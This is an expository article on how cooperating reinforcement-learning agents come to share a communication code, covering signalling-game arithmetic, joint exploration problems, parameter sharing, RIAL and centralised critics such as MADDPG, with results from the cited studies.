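# Training cooperating agents to share a language through shared parameters, gradients between agents, and supervised messages

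## Why agents that learn separately rarely come to share a language

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In the cooperative form, all the agents receive the same reward. Each agent often sees only part of the situation. A delivery robot, for example, may detect that the aisle in front of it is blocked but have no information about the next aisle. Agents can do better by telling each other what they see, so designers give them a channel that carries a symbol or a short list of numbers from one agent into the input of another.

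The designer usually gives the agents a channel but doesn't define what the messages mean. Communication is called emergent when the agents learn its code during training. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, trace this setting to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several options. A protocol is the pair of mappings the players learn, one from what an agent has seen to the message it sends and one from messages to the listener's behaviour. The team has a common language if every agent sends the same message for the same observation and interprets each message the same way.

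Agents that learn separately seldom come to share a language. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) was an early success for deep neural networks on this problem, but its four separately trained agents could not beat a team that had no communication channel. The reason is partly arithmetic and partly how such agents learn.

### The task in words and in symbols

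The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step, the environment is in a state that no agent sees directly. All the agents choose actions at once, each based on its own past observations. The environment then moves to a new state, each agent receives a new private observation, and the team receives a single shared reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the actions.

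Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the model as a tuple:

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states, and $A_i$ the set of actions available to agent $i$. $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the reward that all agents receive. $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can have, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations. $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

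A Dec-POMDP needs little change to include messages. A variant called the Dec-POMDP-Com adds a set of messages with a cost for each, but Amato notes that one can equally treat messages as ordinary actions and observations and subtract their cost from the reward. Lo and Sengupta (2022), in *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, write agent $i$'s message at step $t$ as $m_t^i = \Psi^i(\Omega^i(s_t))$, where $\Omega^i(s_t)$ is what the agent observes and $\Psi^i$ is its private rule for turning observations into messages. The other agents receive the message one step later. They may fail to share a language because nothing in the model makes $\Psi^1$ and $\Psi^2$ the same rule.

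Amato explains that, in theory, if messages are free, instant and noiseless, each agent does best to send its whole observation at every step. But this works only if the other agents can decode it. Separate learners have no planner to compute the whole team's policies and so fix the encoding and decoding together.

A policy, $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$ of its own actions and observations. A value function $V(h)$ estimates the reward still to come after history $h$, and $Q(h,a)$ estimates it for taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning improves such estimates from experience, one step at a time:

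$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow Q(h,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a') - Q(h,a)\,]$$

The bracket, called the temporal-difference error, is the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. TheAI step size $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, adds $\alpha\gamma^t G\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)$ to the policy's parameters $\psi$, where $G$ is the discounted reward collected from that step onward, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Many policy-gradient methods also train a critic, a value estimator used to evaluate the actions and make the updates less noisy.

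In practice, neural networks compute these policies and values, and training adjusts their weights. Backpropagation works backward from the error at the network's output, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. When an agent learns separately, this calculation stops at the network's inputs, which include the messages it receives. A listener that misreads a message can therefore learn to read it differently, but its error never reaches the speaker, whose only feedback is the common reward.

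Trying every policy is not a practical alternative to learning. With two actions, two observations and five steps, a single agent has 31 possible histories and about 2.1 billion deterministic policies, so a team of two has more than $4 \times 10^{18}$ pairs of policies. In the worst case the problem is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential.

### Two meanings of "grounded"

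Papers in this field often blame failure on a lack of grounding, but they use the word for two different things. The term goes back to the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 by imagining someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five notions of grounding that writers often confuse. One is referential grounding, the kind at issue in Harnad's problem, which connects a symbol to what it refers to in the world. Another is communicative grounding, which concerns what speakers have in common. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) finds a similar split between disciplines. Language engineers mostly mean linking words to images or a knowledge base, while cognitive scientists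 mean building up the shared information that lets people understand one another.

The term "grounding" is also ambiguous in work on agents. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) train each agent to send messages from which it could reconstruct its own observation. These messages carry information about the environment, but they acknowledge that "agents need not use the same symbols to mean the same things". Lo and Sengupta (2022) treat "grounding communication" as another name for inducing a common language. A team trained with the 2021 method could therefore still be ungrounded in Lo and Sengupta's sense.

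Here, *grounding* means the tie between messages and the world, and *common language* means agreement among agents on how to use messages. Suppose one agent sends 1 for a red door and 2 for a blue one, while its partner does the reverse. Each agent's messages are grounded, but the two have no common language. If every agent instead sends 1 whatever it sees, they agree perfectly, but their messages carry no information about what they see. A useful team language needs both properties, and a method that supplies one may not supply the other.

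### Counting the codes

The smallest version of Lewis's game shows how rare good codes are. A speaker sees one of $N$ equally likely states and sends one of $N$ messages. The listener sees only the message and must name the state. Both earn 1 if the listener is right and 0 otherwise.

A deterministic speaker assigns a message to each state, which it can do in $N^N$ ways. The listener also has $N^N$ possible rules, so there are $N^N \times N^N$ pairs. A pair is perfect only if the speaker uses a different message for every state and the listener exactly reverses the speaker's rule. There are $N!$ such speaker rules ($N! = N \times (N-1) \times \dots \times 1$), each with only one matching listener rule, so $N!$ pairs are perfect. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) draws the two perfect pairs for $N=2$: message 0 for state 0 and 1 for 1, or the other way round.

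When two agents both speak and listen, each must understand the code the other speaks, but the reward doesn't require the two codes to match. The team can therefore score perfectly in $N! \times N!$ ways, of which only $N!$ use the same code in both directions.

| $N$ | Speaker–listener rule pairs | Perfect pairs | Share perfect | Perfect two-way solutions | Of these, with one code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
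| 2 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 729 | 6 | 0.8% | 36 | 6 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 24 | 0.04% | 576 | 24 |

With four states, then, only one in 24 teams that communicate perfectly in both directions has a common language. The other 23 earn the same reward, so further training on that reward will not give them one.

Such teams appear in *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022), where populations of simple learners play the two-state game and choose their own partners. Some populations split into complementary types that use different codes but understand each other, and each type keeps visiting the other almost exclusively. Neither type gains by switching alone, so the arrangement is stable.

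Adding a third agent can bring the number of perfect solutions back down to $N!$, all of them common languages. Suppose all three agents broadcast and listeners are not told who is speaking. Agent 1 can read a given message in only one way, so it can understand both agents 2 and 3 only if they use the same code. Likewise, agent 2 can understand both agents 1 and 3 only if they use the same code. All three must therefore share one code to play perfectly. The same argument applies to larger teams.

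If the listener knows who is speaking, the agents are no longer under pressure to share a code. Each agent can keep a separate dictionary for each colleague. With three agents and four states, there are $24^3 = 13{,}824$ perfect solutions, and all three agents use the same code in 24 of them. It is easy to reveal the speaker by accident. Lin and colleagues, like Lo and Sengupta, join the incoming messages end to end before the listener's network processes them, so if the order is fixed, a message's position identifies its sender. Agents with separate dictionaries earn full reward as long as the team stays together, but each agent has to learn a dictionary for every partner, and a newcomer cannot interpret anyone's messages.

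### Why trial and error seldom finds a code

Good codes are hard to find because the reward mostly doesn't rise with each step towards one. Foerster and colleagues explain that a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the sender learns to stop sending it. The receiver, in turn, has no reason to heed messages that don't yet mean anything. Researchers call this the joint exploration problem, since the two agents have to stumble on matching halves of a convention together.

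In the smallest game, some agents that learn separately always come to share a language. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) studies learners who pick each option with a probability proportional to the reward it has earned so far. Imagine that the speaker has an urn for each state, with balls in one colour per signal, and the listener has an urn for each signal, with balls in one colour per answer. Each draws a ball and acts on its colour. After a success, both put the ball back and add another of the same colour. Earlier work cited in the paper proved that with two states and two signals, this process always ends in a perfect code. Chance successes in early rounds make one code more likely, and each further success with that code reinforces it.

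With more states, this guarantee no longer holds. Hu and colleagues prove that the success rate still rises on average and converges, but with positive probability the agents settle on a flawed code. The flaws are synonyms (several signals for one state) and bottlenecks (one signal for several states). Suppose there are five states. States 1 and 2 share signal A, state 3 uses both B and C, and states 4 and 5 have one signal each. The team is right four times in five, which is also the efficiency of the flawed code that Hu and colleagues draw. Giving C to state 2 would fix the code, but only if both agents made the change at once. If only the speaker changes, the listener hears C and answers "state 3", so the team loses the successes that A used to bring in state 2. If only the listener changes, the team starts to fail on state 3 whenever the speaker sends C.

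*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes a worse place for agents to get stuck, an equilibrium in which the speaker sends random symbols and the listener ignores them. In some tasks this equilibrium is stable, even though one would expect the faintest pattern in the messages to give the listener something to learn. This happens when there is a single best policy without communication and the messages are close enough to random.

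For example, suppose state 1 occurs 60% of the time and state 2 occurs 40%. A listener that ignores the channel should always say "state 1". Now suppose the speaker develops a mild preference, sending A in state 1 and B in state 2 with probability 55% each. When the listener hears B, state 1 is still the better guess, with a weight of $0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.27$ against $0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.22$, so the listener should keep ignoring the message. B becomes useful to the listener only when the preference passes 60%, and until then the speaker gains nothing by strengthening it. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming equally likely states. Eccles and colleagues add that a common training device, a bonus for randomness that keeps agents exploring, pushes the speaker back towards sending random messages. They often saw agents fail to use the channel at all, though teams that began to use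 it meaningfully went on to find at least a locally optimal code.

Foerster and colleagues analyze a problem in which the speaker's learning signal averages to zero. Agent 1 sees a random bit and sends one bit to agent 2, which sees another random bit and chooses between two actions. The reward is +1 if the two observed bits and the action add up to an even number and −1 if they add up to an odd one. Until agent 2 can use the message, either action earns zero on average, because the bit it cannot see flips the reward's sign half the time. Agent 1's expected temporal-difference error is then zero for every message it could send, so on average it doesn't learn to prefer any of them.

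An independent learner also faces a changing environment, because it treats the other agents as part of that environment and they are learning too. This is called non-stationarity. If a speaker uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, but its listener reads them the other way round, both may notice the failure and switch at the same time, which leaves them still mismatched. The problem is worse when several solutions are equally good. Amato shows that two Q-learners can each have correct values for their own actions and still fail, because two joint policies tie for best and neither agent can tell from its values which one its partner will follow. A signalling game has $N!$ perfect codes, all equally good. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) links non-stationarity, together with the difficulty of telling which agent's choice earned a reward, to "shadowed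 equilibria", good joint solutions that look poor to each agent while it averages over its partner's mistakes. Agents that miss these solutions may end up acting only on their own observations.

Separate policy-gradient learners can follow the same gradient as the whole team and still fail to develop a shared language. Amato reports a result from 2000 by Peshkin and colleagues: if all agents update at the same time on the same episodes, their separate gradient steps add up to the team's gradient step, and they converge to a local optimum. The difficulty comes from the shape of the reward function. In the $N$-state game, when the speaker ignores the state and picks messages uniformly at random, and the listener also guesses uniformly at random, every message and every answer has an expected reward of $1/N$. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and a central computer calculating the same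 update would also get zero. Changing what the agents have in common or the signals that pass between them can help.

Larger tasks make all of this harder. In one test, Foerster and colleagues use a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time. The prisoners can communicate only through a light switch in the room, and one of them must announce when everyone has been there. With four prisoners and ten days, a single agent has $4^{88572}$ possible policies, and the reward comes only at the end. Lin and colleagues observe that random messages also add noise to an already noisy learning signal, and that this problem grows with the number of agents, the range of possible messages and the length of the task.

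### What "decentralised" covers

Amato sorts methods by whether agents are decentralised while they train, while they act, or both. Under centralised training and execution, one controller has all the agents' information and chooses every action, so there is little need for a common language. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, training can use information from all agents, but each agent then acts only on its own observations and the messages it receives. Under decentralised training and execution, each agent is an independent learner, which updates its own network from its own experience and the common reward, without sharing weights or gradients.

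The middle category has no formal definition that Amato knows of, and he counts as centralised any information or coordination that is present during learning but missing during execution. By that standard, parameter sharing, which means using one set of network weights for all agents, is centralised training. The standard implementations of "independent PPO", a popular policy-gradient method for teams, share weights between agents and so are not independent in this sense. Amato considers even agreeing on random seeds a grey area. Most independent methods also assume that every agent runs the same algorithm and updates in step with the rest.

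*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) takes a stricter view, objecting that even a common task reward couples the agents, because symbols may become useful for earning the reward without being tied to what each agent perceives. It therefore favours a setting in which agents influence each other only through their messages. That restriction rules out a great deal for a cooperative team with a task to do, and the common reward is a sensible baseline for comparing other forms of sharing.

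Who controls the agents mostly determines what a trainer can share between them. A laboratory that trains ten robots in a simulator can copy, log and connect whatever it likes, but ten companies whose vehicles meet on a road are unable or unwilling to do the same.

| Shared during training | What it requires | One simulator | Separately owned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A common score that reaches every agent | Yes | If the owners accept the score |
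| Architecture and loss (the quantity training minimises) | A published design | Yes | Yes, as a technical standard |
| Labels | Someone who knows the right answer or the right message | Yes | Where such a source exists |
| Joint observations and actions | A pooled record of what all agents saw and did | Yes | Only if owners disclose their data |
| Weights | One network design and one master copy | Yes | Only if owners give up separate models |
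| Gradients | A link between the networks while they learn | Yes | Only if owners connect their training runs |

Foerster and colleagues defend centralised training by arguing that many real problems, such as training a group of robots, allow the use of a simulator. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls it the dominant model in current research and applications, but warns that the central infrastructure may be infeasible in fully distributed settings or where privacy is critical. Agents that must learn while deployed, with no training phase beforehand, cannot use centralised training.

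### Three routes to a common code

Lo and Sengupta sort the established remedies into three groups. Centralised learning shares models among the agents, which they say grounds communication in a common language "to a certain extent". Differentiable communication passes the listener's error gradient back through the message into the speaker's network, so the speaker learns how its message should have differed. Supervised learning uses ground-truth information, such as known correct answers, to adjust what the agents say. Lin and colleagues gave the same list a year earlier.

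The groups overlap. Lo and Sengupta rightly cite Foerster and colleagues under both of the first two headings, because the best method in that work shares weights and passes gradients between agents. Passing gradients is a step away from decentralised training, as *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* acknowledges. Eccles and colleagues write that it "effectively models multiple agents as a single entity".

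Lin and colleagues, like Lo and Sengupta, object to all three remedies because nature uses none of them. Human language arose without a central module or communication-specific labels, so learning without them must be possible. The argument is fair as a proof that such learning is possible, but it is a weak reason for engineers to give up useful tools, and it understates the help that nature provides. Lin and colleagues mention that bodies and a shared physical world help a new language form, and that consensus may require many generations of trial and error. Foerster and colleagues point out that a human listener signals understanding or confusion while the speaker is still talking, which is far richer feedback than a score at the end of the game. The practical objection is stronger, since separately owned agents may be unable to share weights or gradients. But fully separate training also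 has a drawback, because Lo and Sengupta suspect that agents which learn their messages in isolation form several protocols inside one message space.

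## Sharing one network or one critic among the agents

Agents that learn separately tend to invent different codes, so an obvious remedy is to have them share a network or a critic. Parameter sharing goes furthest. The designer trains one network and gives every agent a copy, which pushes the agents directly towards a common language. A centralised critic, which has no such direct effect, is a value estimator that takes in the observations and actions of the whole team. It is used only during training, and each agent keeps its own policy network. Many systems combine the two methods.

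### One set of weights for the whole team

Foerster and colleagues set out the procedure in 2016 for agents whose networks have a memory. Write $\theta$ for the shared weights. Training then runs like this:

1. At each time step, every agent feeds the network its own inputs: its observation, the messages it has received, its own last action and message, and an index, which is simply a number that identifies the agent.
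2. The network combines these with a hidden state, a running summary of what that agent has met so far in the episode. Each agent keeps its own hidden state.
3. The network outputs a value for each possible action and message, and the agent picks from them.
4. At the end of the episode, the trainer computes the error of every agent at every step, adds up all the gradients, and makes a single update to $\theta$.
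5. When training is over, each agent takes its own copy of $\theta$. From then on, the agents exchange only messages.

When four agents share one network, the trainer has a quarter as many weights to fit as with separate networks, and it can fit them using experience from all four agents. The agents can still act differently at any given moment because they see different things and so have different hidden states.

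### Why copies of one network speak alike

Without the agent index, an agent's message depends only on $\theta$, its observation and its history, so two agents with the same observation and history send the same message (apart from random exploration). An update that changes how one agent reports a red door changes how all of them report it.

The four-state signalling game has 576 perfect two-way solutions. In 552 of them, the two agents use different speaking rules, and in the other 24 they use a common language. A single network without an agent index has only one speaking rule, so any perfect solution it can reach is one of those 24.

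Sharing weights between agents does not ensure that they find one of those 24. The network contains a rule for speaking and a rule for listening, and sharing does not make the second the inverse of the first. There are still 65,536 possible pairs of rules, as with one separate speaker and one separate listener. If the network sends the same symbol whatever it observes, the agents share a language that conveys no information. Pooling the agents' gradients does not help while all messages and guesses are uniformly random, because the expected gradients are all zero. Once a pattern appears, however, sharing spreads it, because a lucky success by any pair of agents reinforces the pattern in the weights that all the agents use.

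Sharing parameters keeps agents from developing separate codes, as can happen when they share nothing. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) put two agents on a five-by-five grid with two items. Each agent could see the score of only one item, and both had to pick up the higher-scoring one at the same moment. They communicated with four symbols and shared no weights, gradients or critic. Success rates passed 95%, but an agent paired with a copy of itself failed because it had learned to read its partner's code and could not read its own. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues propose two remedies, training in larger populations and having the same agent play both roles in some episodes, which amounts to parameter sharing during those episodes.

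Sharing a network no longer guarantees a common language if the network also receives each agent's index. The network of Foerster and colleagues turns each input, including the observation and the index, into a list of 128 numbers and adds the lists together. It could therefore in principle learn a different code for each agent. One code is probably easier to learn than several, since all the data then bear on it, so training still tends to produce a common language.

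### RIAL and the switch riddle

Foerster and colleagues tested sharing with a method called reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), which treats a message as a second kind of action and learns its value by Q-learning. The network has one set of outputs, $Q_u$, for actions in the environment and another, $Q_m$, for messages, and the agent chooses from each set separately. With ten actions and sixteen messages, the network therefore needs 26 outputs instead of the 160 it would need to value every combination. For each choice, the agent takes the highest-valued option 95% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

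Two changes to ordinary deep Q-learning were essential. The first was to disable experience replay, which stores old episodes and trains on them again. An old episode records how a partner responded to a message under an earlier policy, so training on it can mislead the agent. The second was to give each agent its own last action and message as inputs. In RIAL, no gradient passes from the listener to the speaker.

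The main test was the riddle of the prisoners and the light switch. Each day the warden picks one prisoner at random, and only that prisoner can see the switch, change it, or announce that every prisoner has visited the room. The switch works as a one-bit message to the next visitor. The team earns 1 if the announcement is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 if no one makes it within the time limit. The limit is $4n-6$ days for $n$ prisoners, so six days for three prisoners and ten for four.

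With three prisoners, a good code needs only one bit. Anyone who enters after the second day needs to know only whether one or two different prisoners have been there before, because a third would have ended the game. The switch also doesn't show who set it, so a prisoner cannot interpret it differently for each colleague, and the team needs a single code.

Foerster and colleagues tested RIAL and DIAL, their method that passes gradients between agents, with and without sharing. With three prisoners, all four variants learned the best possible policy within 5,000 episodes, and sharing made both methods faster. With four prisoners, RIAL without sharing could not beat a team that had no channel. Foerster and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is for agents to learn the same protocol independently.

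That reading is plausible, but the two teams differed in more than the channel. The team without a channel shared its weights, while RIAL without sharing had to learn to use a channel and lacked the pooled experience that speeds up all learning. Testing a team with neither a channel nor shared weights would have shown how much of the failure was due to language.

In a second test, RIAL failed to learn the task even when the agents shared weights. Two agents each saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, and had to name the other's digit. They could send one bit per step, and four bits arrived before the final guess. Four bits can distinguish sixteen cases, enough for ten digits. The agents received a reward only at the end, 0.5 for each correct guess. A code for ten digits spread over four steps has to be mostly right before it brings much reward, and sharing weights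 does not make the agents more likely to find such a code by chance.

### Sharing in more recent teams

These results are ten years old, and RIAL can do better. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, ran it 25 times on each of two simulated robot tasks, with two bits per message. In one task, a flying observer sees which of four sectors holds the goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. RIAL succeeded 99.8% of the time. In the other, two arms move a bar together, but only one arm knows the target. RIAL succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 49.4% for silent teams and 93.6% for teams using a handwritten two-bit code.

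The hand-written code shows that two bits are enough, so the shortfall comes from the search for a code. Chauhan and Bera confirmed this with another learned channel of the same size, whose success rate rose from 56.2% to 85.7% when they started it with a listener already trained on the hand-written code. Their experiments compare channels and tasks, not ways of sharing a network or critic. But in both tasks one agent always speaks and the other always listens, so there is no second speaker whose language shared weights could align with the first's.

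Few studies directly test sharing in communicating teams, mainly because sharing has become the default. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) uses shared networks for every method it compares, following what it calls a widely adopted convention, and adds an agent index so the network can tell the agents apart. Such a comparison can rank the methods, but it cannot show what sharing contributed to any of them.

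*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) varies whether agents share weights. The agents were trained with PPO to hunt a prey, and in one condition each agent broadcast its policy weights to the others and then replaced its own with the average. Median performance improved, and results varied less from run to run. The agents sent each other only raw observations or weights, never learned messages, so the gain is in the speed and reliability of learning.

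For a team that does invent its messages, the timing of such averaging would matter. Suppose a speaker has a single weight $w$ and sends 1 when $w x > 0$, where $x$ is $+1$ for a red door and $-1$ for a blue one. One agent has learned $w = 1$ and another $w = -1$. Each agent's code distinguishes the doors, but averaging their weights gives $w = 0$, which produces the same message for both doors. If agents average from the first update, their weights never diverge enough for this to happen.

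### When agents need different roles

Sharing one network can also make agents too similar. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1 once, without observing anything. The team earns 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise.

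Agents with their own policies can earn 1 every time. Agents that share a policy and have no index must all choose 0 with the same probability $p$. The chance of hitting one of the two rewarded combinations is

$$J(p) = 2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}.$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $1/4$, so a shared policy can earn at most $2 \times (1/4)^{n/2} = 2/2^n$.

The game rewards only two particular even splits of the team. If it rewarded every even split, the best shared policy would earn $\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$, which also falls as the team grows, but far more slowly.

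| Agents | Best shared policy, two fixed splits | Best shared policy, any even split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 19.6% |

Kuba and colleagues also tested sharing in practice, on simulated robots in which each agent controls some of the joints. Adding sharing to their own method made training noisier and the final policies worse, and it did more harm with six agents than with two. The version with sharing still beat a standard method that shares weights, so the harm was far from exponential.

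Differing observations are part of the reason. The example requires all agents to see exactly the same thing, but messages are useful to a team only when its members see different things. A shared policy can then have the agent near the door open it and the agent near the window close it. It has trouble when agents in similar positions should still act differently, or when they cannot observe what distinguishes them.

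An index solves the example, because "choose 0 if your index is at most $n/2$, otherwise choose 1" is a single policy that earns 1 every time. But a network may fail to learn a solution that it can represent. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, gave agents hidden colours and rewarded each for moving to the landmark of its own colour. Agents with separate networks learned this easily. A shared network with an index did much worse with as few as three colours, and enlarging it in proportion to the number of colours did not fix this. Christianos and colleagues conclude that the agents' updates interfere, so that a step that improves one agent's behaviour overwrites something another agent needs.

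Their alternative, selective parameter sharing, groups the agents before reinforcement learning starts. All agents first act at random while the trainer records what happens. An encoder network then turns each agent's index into a short list of numbers, and a decoder uses that list, together with the agent's observation and action, to predict its next observation and reward. The list is the decoder's only information about the agent's identity, so agents whose observations and rewards follow the same rules end up with similar lists. A clustering algorithm groups agents with similar lists, and each group shares one network.

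The table gives the best returns that Christianos and colleagues recorded on three of their tasks. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with index | One network per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 agents, five hidden colours | −388 | −1,339 | −722 | −379 |
| 8 warehouse robots, two types | 0.28 | 0.55 | 10.35 | 20.88 |
| 10 StarCraft units, three types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

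The warehouse row shows the risk of giving up sharing altogether. Rewards in that task are rare, and robots that learned alone hardly learned at all. Pooling let the other robots learn from one robot's lucky delivery.

Results for the index are mixed. On the same StarCraft map, *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that it brought no improvement and slowed training, although it helped in smaller teams with one type of unit. That paper's method gives each agent its own pruned part of a common network. *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for each type of agent. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (2026) reports that an architecture built for robots with different roles outperformed four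 established communication methods on two mixed-team tasks. The architecture differs from those methods in more than how it shares parameters, so the result shows only that such teams can do well with separate policies for separate roles.

Selective sharing would not help the team in the example of Kuba and colleagues. Those agents all have the same options and, under random play, the same rewards, so the clustering would put them in a single group. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which groups agents by the conditions they act under, cannot detect when identical agents should do different jobs.

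These fixes can also keep the agents from sharing one language. Two groups with separate networks can develop two dialects, just as two separate agents can. An index that lets agents take different roles also lets them use different codes. To get varied behaviour with one language, a designer would have to keep the index, and anything computed from it, out of the part of the network that produces and reads messages.

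### The centralised critic

With a centralised critic, the agents keep separate policies, but the critic learns from all the agents' information. The best-known early version is MADDPG, introduced by Lowe, Wu and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that few people still use MADDPG itself, but its central idea has spread widely.

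Each agent $i$ has a policy network, or actor, $\mu_i$, which turns its own observation $o_i$ into an action $a_i$. A message counts as an action. Each agent also has a critic $Q_i$, whose input is the observations of all agents, written $\mathbf{x}$, and the actions of all agents. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Every agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise added for exploration.
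2. The trainer stores the joint observation, all the actions, the rewards and the next joint observation.
3. It draws a batch of stored steps and computes a target for each, $y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N')$. The primes on $Q_i'$ and on the actions mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target from jumping about.
4. It adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and $y$.
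5. It adjusts the actor in the direction that the critic rates more highly:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\right]$$

The first factor in this expression is how agent $i$'s action changes with its weights, and the second is how the critic's estimate changes with that action. After training, the designer discards the critics and keeps the actors, which use only their own observations.

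The critic helps by removing one source of non-stationarity. If a record includes every agent's action, what happened next depends only on the state and those actions, not on the agents' policies at the time. Old records stay valid, so MADDPG can use the experience replay that RIAL had to give up.

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG on a small communication task. A speaker sees the colour of the target landmark, and a listener sees three coloured landmarks but does not know which is the target. Both get more reward the closer the listener gets to the target. After 25,000 episodes, listeners reached the target 84.0% of the time when trained with MADDPG, 32.0% with DDPG (the single-agent method that MADDPG extends) and 13.6% with REINFORCE. In the DDPG teams, the speaker repeated one symbol and the listener went to the middle of the landmarks, which is the best position for a listener that ignores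 the speaker's messages.

### Whether a critic grounds messages

The critic can train the speaker what to say only if the listener responds to messages, because a message's value depends on what the listener does after hearing it. If the listener ignores the channel, every message leads to the same result, so an accurate critic assigns them all the same value and the speaker's gradient is zero. The listener, in turn, cannot learn to use the messages while they are random. The critic has access to the target's color, so it assigns a high value to moving to the red landmark when the target is red and to the blue landmark when the target is blue. The listener cannot tell the two cases apart, so its updates average out and it goes back to the middle.

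In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) prove a general form of this. They compare a central critic with local critics that each see only one agent's history and actions. Once the critics have trained long enough to be accurate, a local critic's estimate equals the central critic's estimate averaged over everything the agent cannot see. The actor cannot see those things either, and it does the same averaging over many updates. Both kinds of critic therefore give the policies the same expected gradient.

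Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each pick one of three actions. If both pick the first, the team earns 11, but if one picks the first and the other the second, it loses 30. When both agents start by choosing at random, the first action is worth $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 \approx -6.3$ to each on average, while the third is worth 3.7 to one agent and 1.7 to the other. The central critic soon learns that both picking the first action is worth 11. But an agent that picks the first action still gets the 11 only a third of the time, so both agents move away from that action. In 50 runs per method, teams with either kind of critic settled on the third action and a reward of 5. A single controller choosing for both agents reached the reward of 11.

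They also prove that a central critic makes the policy updates at least as noisy as a local one does. In another of their games, cereal is worth 3 with milk and nothing with vodka. If the partner picks at random, a local critic always gives cereal a value of 1.5, while a central one gives it 3 half the time and 0 the other half. The average is the same, but the agent's updates vary more with the central critic. This can matter for teams that need to gather information. In a task where agents can listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors, teams with a central critic gave up listening and opened an agreed door at the start.

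The proofs assume accurate critics, but accuracy is hard to achieve during training, which probably explains MADDPG's advantage. Estimates from both kinds of critic go out of date as the agents' policies change. Lyu and colleagues argue that a central critic generally copes better because it receives the partners' actions as input and so learns from steadier targets, while a local critic has to average over those actions. Lowe and colleagues observed that older policy-gradient methods could learn to communicate when the listener only had to name what the speaker saw, in a single step, but failed when the listener had to travel to a landmark over many steps. This is consistent with noise and delay causing the failure. Lyu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which central critics are less biased and local ones less noisy, and the two performed about equally well in most of their test tasks.

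The critic's input also matters. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) shows that a critic given the true state of the environment instead of the agents' histories can add both bias and variance. In a communicating team, for example, the state may include the landmarks' positions but not what the listener has heard. The critic then gives the same value to a listener that knows the target and one that doesn't.

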